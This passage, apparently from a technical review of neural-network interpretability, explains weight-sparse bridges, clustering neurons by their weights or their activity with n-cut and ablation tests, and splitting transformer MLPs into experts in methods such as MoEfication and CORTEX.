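Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the units designed for this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the program ends up multiplying all the zeros too. Special code can do better when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but training also has to calculate updates for the zero weights to decide which should become nonzero again.

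Bridges add to the compute needed for training. With eight blocks, computing every hybrid run means running 36 blocks in each network, compared with eight for an ordinary pass. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits small in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both the size limit and the amount of compute required as unsolved problems.

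To reduce the compute required, Gao and colleagues propose bridging only a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. The student would then need to train only on text relevant to that behaviour, which could make the method practical for models far too large to convert completely.

The narrower the text, however, the easier it is for a student to match the dense network by a shortcut. The pruned circuits that chose a pronoun from the wrong name had this problem, and a student whose weights are free to change has even more shortcuts available. A useful test for a bridge trained on narrow text is to hold back some unusual examples of the behaviour and check that the hybrid runs and the edits still work on them.

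Little evidence has appeared since 2025 on whether bridges work beyond these small examples. The code for *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* includes bridge training, but the experiments concern sparse models on their own. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) links two models more loosely, by learning a map from component importance in a small model to component importance in a large one. That map can suggest where in the large model to look for a circuit, but it doesn't translate activations, so a researcher can't use it to carry an edit from one model to the other.

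## Grouping neurons by the weights between them

A student is a separate network, so a researcher has to show that it resembles the original. Clustering avoids this problem because it sorts the trained network's own neurons into groups by the weights between them, without changing any weights or outputs. But a clustering program always returns groups, even for a network with random weights, so the researcher still has to check whether the groups reflect anything the network learned. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) presents a method for finding such groups and a control for judging them.

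### Scoring a division of the network

The method treats the network as a graph whose nodes include the inputs and outputs. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the corresponding network weight, so 0.9 and −0.9 are treated the same. The graph leaves out biases. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, each node is a channel, the output of one filter.

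A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For a division into k groups, X₁ to X_k,

n-cut = Σ_i (weight of edges leaving X_i) / (volume of X_i)

If we pick one of the k groups at random, then follow an edge attached to its neurons, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of ending up outside the group is n-cut/k.

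Suppose a network has three layers of two neurons each, forming two tracks, a₁–a₂–a₃ and b₁–b₂–b₃. Weights within a track are 0.9, and weights between tracks are 0.1. The end neurons have degree 1 and the middle neurons have degree 2, so each track has a volume of 4. The four edges between the tracks add up to 0.4, so splitting the network by track gives an n-cut of 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2. Swapping the two middle neurons changes the groups to a₁, b₂, a₃ and b₁, a₂, b₃. All four edges of weight 0.9 now cross between groups, and the n-cut is 3.6/4 + 3.6/4 = 1.8. The chance that a random walk leaves its group in one step rises from 10% to 90%.

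### Spectral clustering

A network with hundreds of neurons has far too many possible divisions to score them all. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division without guaranteeing the best one:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A). Given a list with one number for each neuron, L replaces each number with its difference from the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers.
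3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, each neuron's number is close to its neighbours' average, so strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers.
4. Use each neuron's entries in these k eigenvectors as its coordinates.
5. Group the neurons with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest group centre and then recalculates the centres.

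In the two-track network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has a 1 for every neuron. The next eigenvalue is 0.2, and its eigenvector has a 1 for every a neuron and a −1 for every b neuron. For a₁, the neighbours' weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is 0.2 less than a₁'s own value of 1. All the neurons in a track have the same coordinates, so k-means separates the two tracks. No two-way split can have an n-cut below the sum of the two eigenvalues, which is 0.2, so this split has the lowest possible n-cut.

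The eigenvalues can also help choose k. In this example they are 0, 0.2, 1, 1, 1.8 and 2. A layered network's eigenvalues are always symmetrical around 1, so only the lower half is informative. The largest jump in that half comes after the second value, which suggests two groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes the same way of counting modules. A modular network with four separate inputs should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1.

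### The shuffled-weights control

A low n-cut can come from the sizes of the weights alone. If a layer has a few large weights and many near zero, a program can usually divide the network by cutting mostly small ones, wherever the large ones are. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times. They use the n-cut to measure absolute clusterability, with lower values meaning more clusterable, and compare it with the n-cuts of the shuffled networks to measure relative clusterability. If training had no effect on how the weights were arranged, the trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled networks less than 2% of the time.

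### Effects of pruning and learning

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported the team's first results and was later replaced by the 2021 paper and a companion study. The team trained image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then gradually pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. They divided each network into four groups of neurons and compared it with 320 shuffled versions of itself.

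All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset) were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, as were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). Of the ten trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), only one was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers, with a test accuracy of about 42%.

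Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the networks more clusterable. All the digit and clothing networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, as were nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. The researchers had thought dropout might make networks less clusterable, since it discourages a neuron from relying on only a few others.

The 2021 paper used 12 groups and 50 shuffles. The table shows the results for digits and for two sets of images made of random pixels with random labels. One set had 60,000 images, too many for the network to learn, and the other had 3,000, few enough to memorise.

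| Training data | Pruned | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Random, not learned | Yes | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random, memorised | Yes | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

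Pruning itself accounts for most of the increase in absolute clusterability. It lowered the n-cut by 1.14 in the digit networks trained without dropout, and by 0.95 in networks that had learned nothing. Someone who compared a pruned network's n-cut with the dense original's could easily mistake this effect for structure that pruning had exposed.

Only networks that had learned something were consistently more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights, and pruning widened that gap from 0.14 to 0.30 in the digit networks. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights, leaving the zeros in place. These networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained ones, so both the pattern of connections and the sizes of the remaining weights contribute to clusterability.

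The results for memorised images make it harder to interpret the clusters as meaningful parts. Random images with random labels have no sensible subtasks, yet memorising them produced a gap of 0.41, larger than the gap for digits without dropout. Relative clusterability therefore seems to be a sign of learning in general.

The pruned networks were also far from modular in absolute terms. An n-cut of 8.88 with 12 groups means that a random step along the weights has a 74% chance of leaving its group, compared with about 86% in a network before any training. The results changed little between 4 and 12 groups, but with only two groups, none of the 40 pruned networks was more modular than all of its shuffled versions.

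### Convolutional and larger networks

The pattern was less consistent in convolutional networks. In small ones trained on digits or clothing, pruning lowered the n-cut in most cases, but no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. For CIFAR-10, Filan and colleagues used a larger design called VGG, which reached about 90% accuracy. Without pruning, only 1 of 25 networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. With pruning, all five networks trained with dropout did, averaging 6.34 against 7.98 for the shuffles. Pruned networks trained with neither dropout nor a penalty on large weights averaged 8.13 against 3.60, so shuffling made them far more clusterable.

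Penalties on large weights also gave erratic results. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they judged that the low score did not describe the main part of the network. Checking the sizes of the groups before trusting a low score would catch this problem.

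Filan and colleagues also tested six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the differences were small. The n-cut was 7.2% below the shuffles' average in ResNet-18, 5.0% below in VGG-16 and only 1.4% below in ResNet-50. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, probably because its design has separate branches. Its shuffles averaged 2.94, so nearly all of that clusterability came from the design and the sizes of the weights.

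### Tasks built to need two parts

If clusters form because different parts of a network do different jobs, a task with two separate jobs should produce clearer clusters. To test this, Filan and colleagues squeezed two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves belonged to the same class, so the network could get the answer from either half. In the "different" version, the network had to identify both halves, add their class numbers and give the last digit of the sum.

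| Task, after pruning | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| Digits, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Clothing, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Clothing, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

The results for digits fit the prediction well, but those for clothing images hardly do. Even for digits, a lower n-cut doesn't show that one group of neurons handles the left half and another the right. To test this, a researcher would have to ablate each group and see which half the network misclassifies.

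Another test went against the idea. The researchers trained networks on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines to be counted, expecting different regions to specialise in each kind of picture. This should have made the networks more clusterable than those trained on either kind alone, but their n-cuts fell in between.

Clusters can also start as random groups. Before training some networks, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After ordinary training and pruning on digits, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 without the tags, and accuracy was almost unchanged. Training may have given the tagged groups different functions, but the n-cut doesn't measure that.

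### Whether the clusters do anything

Béna and Goodman's two-part networks showed that a clear division in the graph may have little relation to function. The two-track network above has a graph modularity score of only 0.4, below the level at which most of their measures detected specialisation.

In an early test, the 2020 paper examined one clothing classifier with ten clusters. The researchers ablated the part of a cluster in a single layer and compared the damage with that from ablating 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. Many parts were tiny or made little difference, but some clearly mattered. The researchers then ablated pairs of important parts. If part X no longer mattered once part Y was gone, they inferred that X passed its information through Y. By this test, the parts of one cluster in different layers seemed to pass information to each other, as they should if the cluster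 works as a unit.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to larger networks. They also divided each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They used these measures:

- Importance: how far accuracy falls when the group is ablated.
- Coherence by class: the largest fall in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. A large value means the group matters much more for some classes than for others.
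- Coherence by input: how strongly a single image can activate the whole group, when the researchers optimise the image for that purpose.

Each group's score is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's result and μ is the average result for random groups. A score of 1 means no difference from the random average. A group twice as important as a random one scores 1.33, and a group half as important scores 0.67. The table gives the average scores for clusters based on the weights of the whole network.

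| Network | Importance | Coherence by class | Coherence by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

On average, clusters were more important than random groups in two of the five networks. Hod and colleagues emphasize a different statistic, which measures whether unusually many clusters rank near the top in importance when compared with random groups. By that measure, every network had more clusters of high importance than chance would produce. Both results can hold if a few clusters matter a great deal and many hardly matter.

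The average score also makes uneven results look worse than they are. If one cluster is 1.9 times as important as a random group and another is 0.1 times as important, their average importance equals that of a random group, but their average score is only 0.75.

The few very important clusters could have a less interesting explanation. Clustering by weights may put neurons with large weights together, and ablating many such neurons at once would do unusual damage whether or not they shared a function. The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in total weight. Matching them on total weight too would help rule out this explanation.

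The evidence for shared function is weaker. When Hod and colleagues clustered each layer separately, using only its connections to adjacent layers, coherence by input was slightly above chance in all five networks, with scores from 1.00 to 1.10. But the clusters were less specific to particular classes than random groups, even in VGG-16, where the clusters were more important. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to choose groups for further study, since it can't identify what a group does.

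### The rescaling problem

The main objection to clustering by weights is that networks with identical behaviour can have very different graphs. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation becomes 10 times as large. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same input as before.

Suppose we do this to a₂ in the two-track network. Its incoming weights become 9 and 1, and its outgoing weights become 0.09 and 0.01. The n-cut for the split by track rises from 0.2 to 0.314. Moving a₃ into the other group now gives a lower score, 0.303, because its edge to b₂ has a weight of 0.1 and its edge to a₂ only 0.09. But a₃ still depends on a₂ as much as before, because a₂'s activation is 10 times larger.

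The shuffle control does not solve this problem, because shuffling scatters the rescaled neuron's large incoming weights across the layer. Rescaling can therefore change both a network's n-cut and how the network compares with its shuffled versions.

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have small Laplacian eigenvalues, and so a low n-cut, training could have achieved this just by rescaling neurons. To prevent this, after every step they rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to form a vector of length √2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. This gives the original and rescaled versions of a₂ the same graph. Their other measurements used the weights as trained, except that in convolutional networks they accounted for rescaling by batch normalisation.

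Normalising removes the ambiguity, but using √2 for every neuron is only a convention. It doesn't reflect how active each neuron is on real inputs, so a large weight from a neuron that is almost always inactive still looks important.

Another option is to build the graph from activations. Hod and colleagues also tried this, using the rank correlation between neurons' activations, which doesn't change if one neuron's activations are all multiplied by 10. They found no clear overall advantage over using weights, although on the CIFAR-10 network the average score for coherence by input was 1.33 with activations and 0.87 with weights.

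A third solution is to use gradients. If a neuron's activation grows tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation also shrinks tenfold, so the product of activation and gradient, a common attribution score, stays the same.

### Layered graphs and shared functions

Other graph methods also have trouble with layered networks. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used the Louvain algorithm, which moves neurons between groups to raise the graph modularity score. In small networks trained to navigate a grid, it tended to split modules that spanned several layers. Inputs connected to many neurons were particularly difficult to handle. Soligo and colleagues assigned the inputs last, then merged groups if the merged groups were more isolated or more similar to groups based on correlated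 activations.

The resulting modules corresponded to movement along different axes, and the researchers checked these roles by changing the weights. But they had trained the networks with a penalty on connections between distant neurons, which encouraged the modules to form. Even under the strongest penalty, both modules in one task shared the input that identified the target, because both needed it.

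Methods that put each neuron in exactly one group generally have difficulty with shared parts. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) describes tests on networks trained on tasks with a known structure. The graph modularity score often failed when the task reused a subfunction, and in a densely connected network it was zero for every number of groups.

### Clustering neurons in transformers

In a transformer, MLP neurons in different layers have no direct weights between them, because they communicate through the residual stream. Some researchers therefore cluster the neurons within one layer by how similar their incoming weights are. The resulting groups contain neurons that read similar information instead of neurons that feed each other. Rescaling can affect these groups too, since k-means compares the lengths of the weight vectors as well as their directions.

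Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, divided each MLP in the language model T5-Large into 128 groups of 32 neurons. A small added network chose 20% of the groups to run for each input. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, the full model scored 81.3%, weight-based groups 78.7%, and random groups 75.0%. When the researchers chose groups using the true activations instead of the small network's predictions, weight-based groups scored 80.9% and random groups 80.0%. Grouping by weights therefore helped mainly by making it easier to predict which groups an input would need. Many newer models have an extra set of weights that gates each MLP neuron, and *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) adapts the method by clustering those gate weights.

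Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested whether such groups match particular subjects. In an image model and the language model Mistral 7B, they selected the neurons that were especially active on one class of image or type of text, and measured how concentrated these neurons were in a few groups. The concentration was greater in the trained models than in randomly initialised ones, and was strongest in the early layers of the image model and the early and late layers of Mistral. Some of this concentration is to be expected, because neurons with similar incoming weights tend to be active on similar inputs. The comparison used only one random network for each model, and the researchers did not ablate the groups themselves.

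In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) built the graph from attribution scores instead of weights. They scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by activation times gradient on ten million prompts, and connected neurons that ranked highly on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then found groups of up to 128 neurons, which could span many layers.

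One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Ablating it changed the model's predictions after "an" by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The researchers also tried keeping only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers: these six and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt. The median divergence was then 0.053, although attention and all the other layers were intact.

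This is much stronger evidence of function than a low n-cut, but it covers only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency for one or more layers, and on 3.3%, at least one group passed them for twelve or more. The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over more neurons, or on small groups that the search missed.

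## Grouping neurons by activity and turning groups into experts

Grouping neurons by activity compares what they do while the network runs. It can therefore separate neurons that have similar weights but do unrelated things on real inputs, and group neurons in distant layers that work together without a direct weight between them. However, the groups depend on which inputs the researcher chose. Some methods also turn the groups into experts, which are sub-networks that run only on some inputs. This changes how the network runs and sometimes changes its weights.

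### From a table of neurons to a tested module

The researcher begins with a table with one row for each neuron. In a neuron-by-input table, each column is a text and each entry records how active the neuron was on that text. In a neuron-by-task table, each column is a task and each entry is an estimate of how much the neuron affected the answers. Activity is easier to record, but a neuron can be very active without affecting the output.

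A researcher can estimate a neuron's effect by applying the attribution score used for edges to the neuron's activations on two prompts with different right answers. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and later layers use that difference.

The researcher then clusters neurons with similar rows, or picks the top-scoring neurons for each task and checks which tasks share them. To test a group, the researcher ablates it and compares the damage on the group's own tasks with the damage on other tasks. Ablating the top neurons for a task will almost always harm that task, so the test is more convincing on a related task that wasn't used to choose the neurons.

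*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) reduces this comparison to a single number, the selective lesion score, which is the damage to the target subject minus the average damage to the other subjects. If removing a group raises the loss by 0.16 on code and by an average of 0.01 on the other subjects, the group scores 0.15. A group whose removal raises the loss by 0.16 on every subject scores zero, because it is important but not specialised.

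### Sorting neurons into 5 to 20 modules

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort neurons and texts into K modules at the same time. Each neuron and each text belongs to exactly one module, so every module pairs a group of neurons with the texts on which they should be most active. The researchers ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on texts from a collection of instructions. For each text, they recorded the average size of every MLP neuron's activation, adjusted so that naturally strong and weak neurons were comparable.

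Their method looks for the division with the highest value of

(average activation inside the modules) × (balance score)

A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts, and the balance score is the harmonic mean of these sizes. Without the balance score, the best division might have one huge module and many tiny ones. The program starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same for each text. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module.

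Suppose four neurons have these activations, relative to their own averages:

| | Code | Maths | Poem | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| c | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| d | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With two modules, the best division groups a and b with code and maths, and c and d with the poem and the letter. The average activation inside the modules is 1, each module has a size of 4, and the score is 4. With four modules, each neuron is paired with a different text. The average activation rises to 1.5, but the score falls to 1.5 because each module has a size of 1. We can't determine from either number whether the network has two modules or four.

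The real results follow the same pattern. In the 7-billion-parameter model, going from 5 to 20 modules raised the average activation from 0.45 to 1.01 and lowered the overall score by 86%. The balance score fell by a factor of 16.3, close to the factor of 16 that equal-sized modules would give. The method therefore probably formed modules of similar size at every setting, though a network's real functions could differ greatly in size.

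Dividing the 3-billion-parameter model into 10 modules produced one for algorithmic programming and one for writing. Dividing it into 20 produced more specialised programming modules, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems, and separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. The module names come from a language model's summaries of the texts that activated each module most, so similar names do not guarantee that the modules contain the same neurons. Counting how many of the debugging module's neurons were in the programming module of the 10-module division would test the hierarchy directly.

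The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a text's category from only the average activity of each module. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 63% with 5 modules, 78% with 10, and 82% with 15 or 20. The point where accuracy levels off could help someone choose K, the number of modules, but it probably depends on how many categories the texts have. Accuracy was still 80% with 20 modules made by an ordinary clustering method, so a less careful division keeps much of this information. These results show only that module activity differs between categories. A researcher would have to ablate the programming module to show that the model needs it to write programs.

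### Shared neurons across 46 tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a neuron-by-task table and tested their groups by ablation. Their 46 tasks came from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. One social task changes "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition" and asks how Ali feels.

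They scored the MLP neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top 0.1% for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. For the ablation test, they ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of a different task's top neurons with those from an altered version of the prompt it was running.

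| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. Ablation lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on other tasks. The pattern held in all six models, although the ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

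The groups are less separate than the word "module" might suggest. For sets of equal size, the 12.9% overlap between tasks in the same domain means that two such tasks typically share about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, which is still nearly 60 times what two random sets would share.

The damage also depends on the ablation rule. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the altered prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removes information. In one 32-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues found that mean ablation lowered accuracy in the neurons' own domain by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for physical or social reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell by about 0.6 points, so the neurons were still selective, but the model could usually do the tasks without them.

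To check whether the tasks themselves produced the pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. This suggests that the division between kinds of reasoning depends on the model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is a weak control because it is much smaller and usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

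### How much the set-up decides the answer

The cutoff for choosing neurons has a large effect on how modular a model looks:

| Top neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Some of the decline occurs because larger sets overlap more by chance. But two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the 10.2% overlap between domains. The more likely explanation, which Han and colleagues also give, is that the most important neurons are specialised and many less important ones serve several domains.

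The choice of tasks matters too. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several pairs differ only in whether the problem uses digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples, so some of their common neurons may respond to the format rather than to physics. Three social tasks use a similar template, so comparing their neurons with those of the physical tasks would help separate the effect of format from that of subject.

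Han and colleagues controlled for similar wording. When they grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, the four groups matched the tasks' four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by the meaning of the prompts, measured with a sentence-embedding model, scored 0.39. Overlap was still higher within domains after they adjusted for similarity in meaning, but the effect was much smaller than when they adjusted for shared words alone. Similarity between prompts therefore accounts for only part of the pattern.

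They also set the clustering program to form four groups. A finer division might have separated arithmetic from code, since tasks of the same type shared the most neurons. With five modules, Yu and colleagues found one for both maths and code, which fits the formal domain. But they could find a translation module only because their texts included translation, and a study with no social tasks could not find a social module. The two studies give good evidence that some neurons specialise in broad kinds of task, but little evidence that a language model has any particular number of modules.

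### Splitting an MLP into experts

If different inputs use different groups of neurons, a model can save computation by running only the groups each input uses. MoEfication, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, splits a trained MLP's neurons into groups that serve as experts, without altering the weights. They observed that 90% of inputs to a fine-tuned T5-Large model activated fewer than 5% of its MLP neurons. In a randomly initialised model, about half the neurons are active, so the sparse activity comes from training.

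Zhang and colleagues grouped neurons by activity as well as by weights. They built a graph in which the connection between each pair of neurons had a strength equal to the product of their activations, summed over the inputs on which both were active. A graph-partitioning program then divided the neurons into groups of equal size, or experts, with strong connections inside each group. The router, the small network that chooses which experts to run, learned to predict each expert's total activation from the layer's input.

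An MLP's output is a sum of one term per neuron, so dividing the neurons into groups does not change the total. Suppose four neurons have output weights of 2, −1, 4 and 1, with the first two in expert 1 and the last two in expert 2.

| Input | Activations | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Both experts | Expert 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

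Running both experts always gives the original output. Skipping expert 2 doesn't change the output on input X, where both its neurons output 0, but it causes an error on input Y. The example uses ReLU, which turns negative inputs into exactly 0, but many newer models use smoother functions that turn them into small nonzero numbers. If the third neuron's activation on input X were −0.05 instead of 0, skipping expert 2 would leave −0.2 out of the output.

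With the best grouping and router, the converted models kept more than 95% of their performance while using 10–30% of the MLP weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers have functional partitions. Good performance is weak evidence for this, because random groups worked nearly as well when the researchers used the true activations to choose which groups to run. If 205 of a layer's 4,096 neurons are active and scattered at random, about 103 of its 128 experts contain at least one of them. Running only 26 experts would then leave out some active neurons, but the most strongly active ones apparently matter most.

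Several of the same researchers later wrote *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023). Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that modularity can emerge in a pretrained model without anyone designing it.

### A new layer with thousands of experts

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents Mixture of Decoders, which also replaces an MLP with experts. It trains a new layer to reproduce the frozen MLP's outputs, as a transcoder does, instead of dividing up the MLP's trained weights. The new layer's output matrix starts as all zeros.

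A transcoder's output is a combination of a few fixed vectors, one for each active feature, which limits how well it can imitate the original layer. In a Mixture of Decoders, each expert is a list of multipliers, one for each entry of the output. The layer computes

output = (Σ_n a_n c_n) × (Dᵀz), multiplying entry by entry

where z holds the activations of ordinary dense neurons, D is an output matrix that all the experts share, c_n is expert n's list of multipliers, and a_n is its strength, which is zero for all but a few experts. Suppose Dᵀz is (2, 1, −1). Expert 1 has multipliers (1, 0.5, 0) and a strength of 1, and expert 2 has multipliers (0, 2, 1) and a strength of 0.5. The combined multipliers are (1, 1.5, 0.5), and the output is (2, 1.5, −0.5).

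Each expert needs only a list of multipliers, so a layer can have many experts. The GPT-2 version has 21,490 per layer. Across 108 layers trained on four language models with up to three billion parameters, Oldfield and colleagues found that their layers matched the original outputs better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. Their layers and the transcoders did about equally well on 34 tests of whether the experts or features represented recognisable concepts and could steer the model.

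The more accurate method is harder to interpret because all the neurons in z can be active at once, and they may be as polysemantic as those in the original MLP. A researcher who knows which expert is on can tell how it rescales the output, but not how the dense neurons produced the values it rescales.

### Continuing to train the original model

CORTEX starts from trained weights but continues to train them. Meng and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using text from six labelled domains: general text, code, maths, biomedicine, law and reasoning. They divided the weight matrices into blocks of one attention head or 128 MLP neurons. Each block has seven assignment weights, one for a shared module and one for each domain, which add up to 1.

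The gradients from each domain determine these assignments. If most domains would change a block in similar ways, its assignment shifts towards the shared module. If one domain has an unusually large gradient that points in a different direction from the others, the assignment shifts towards that domain's module. The assignments then control how much of each domain's update a block receives in further training. A block with weights of 0.1 for the shared module, 0.8 for code and 0.02 for each other domain receives 90% of the update from code and 12% of the update from law.

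Meng and colleagues compared CORTEX with several ways of turning a dense model into one with experts, using the same amount of training text for each. The losses below are averages over the six domains.

| Method | How it forms modules | Loss, 8B | Loss, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | None | 1.868 | 1.608 |
| Mixture of experts | Six copies of each MLP; a router picks one per token | 1.832 | 1.531 |
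| UpIT | The same, but with MLPs saved at different points in training | 1.802 | 1.527 |
| Self-MoE | Six low-rank adapters, one per domain, with a router | 1.795 | 1.515 |
| CORTEX | Soft assignment of existing blocks; no router | 1.730 | 1.479 |

All six copies in the mixture of experts start out identical, so any difference between them must come from the later training and not from a division already present in the original MLP.

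In CORTEX's 8B model, removing a module raised the loss by 0.156 on its own domain and by 0.011 on the others. Removing randomly reassigned blocks, scaled to take away the same total weight, was much less selective, with a selective lesion score of 0.043 compared with 0.145 for the modules. Hod and colleagues did not scale their random groups to match total weight.

But Meng and colleagues also trained a model whose assignments were random and never changed. Removing one of its modules still did about 3.5 times as much damage to the paired domain as to the others. Since the blocks had no special connection to those domains beforehand, training must have created this specialisation. Some of the specialisation in CORTEX probably arises in the same way. Removing CORTEX's chosen blocks from Qwen3 before the extra training would show how much was already there.

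### Faster models and more readable models

Of these methods, only MoEfication clearly makes the original model faster. Running 25% of the MLP neurons doubled its speed on a CPU and made it 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. The other parts of the model still run in full, which limits the gain. If the MLPs take two-thirds of the running time and become four times as fast, the whole model becomes only twice as fast. The skipped experts stay in memory, since the next token may need them.

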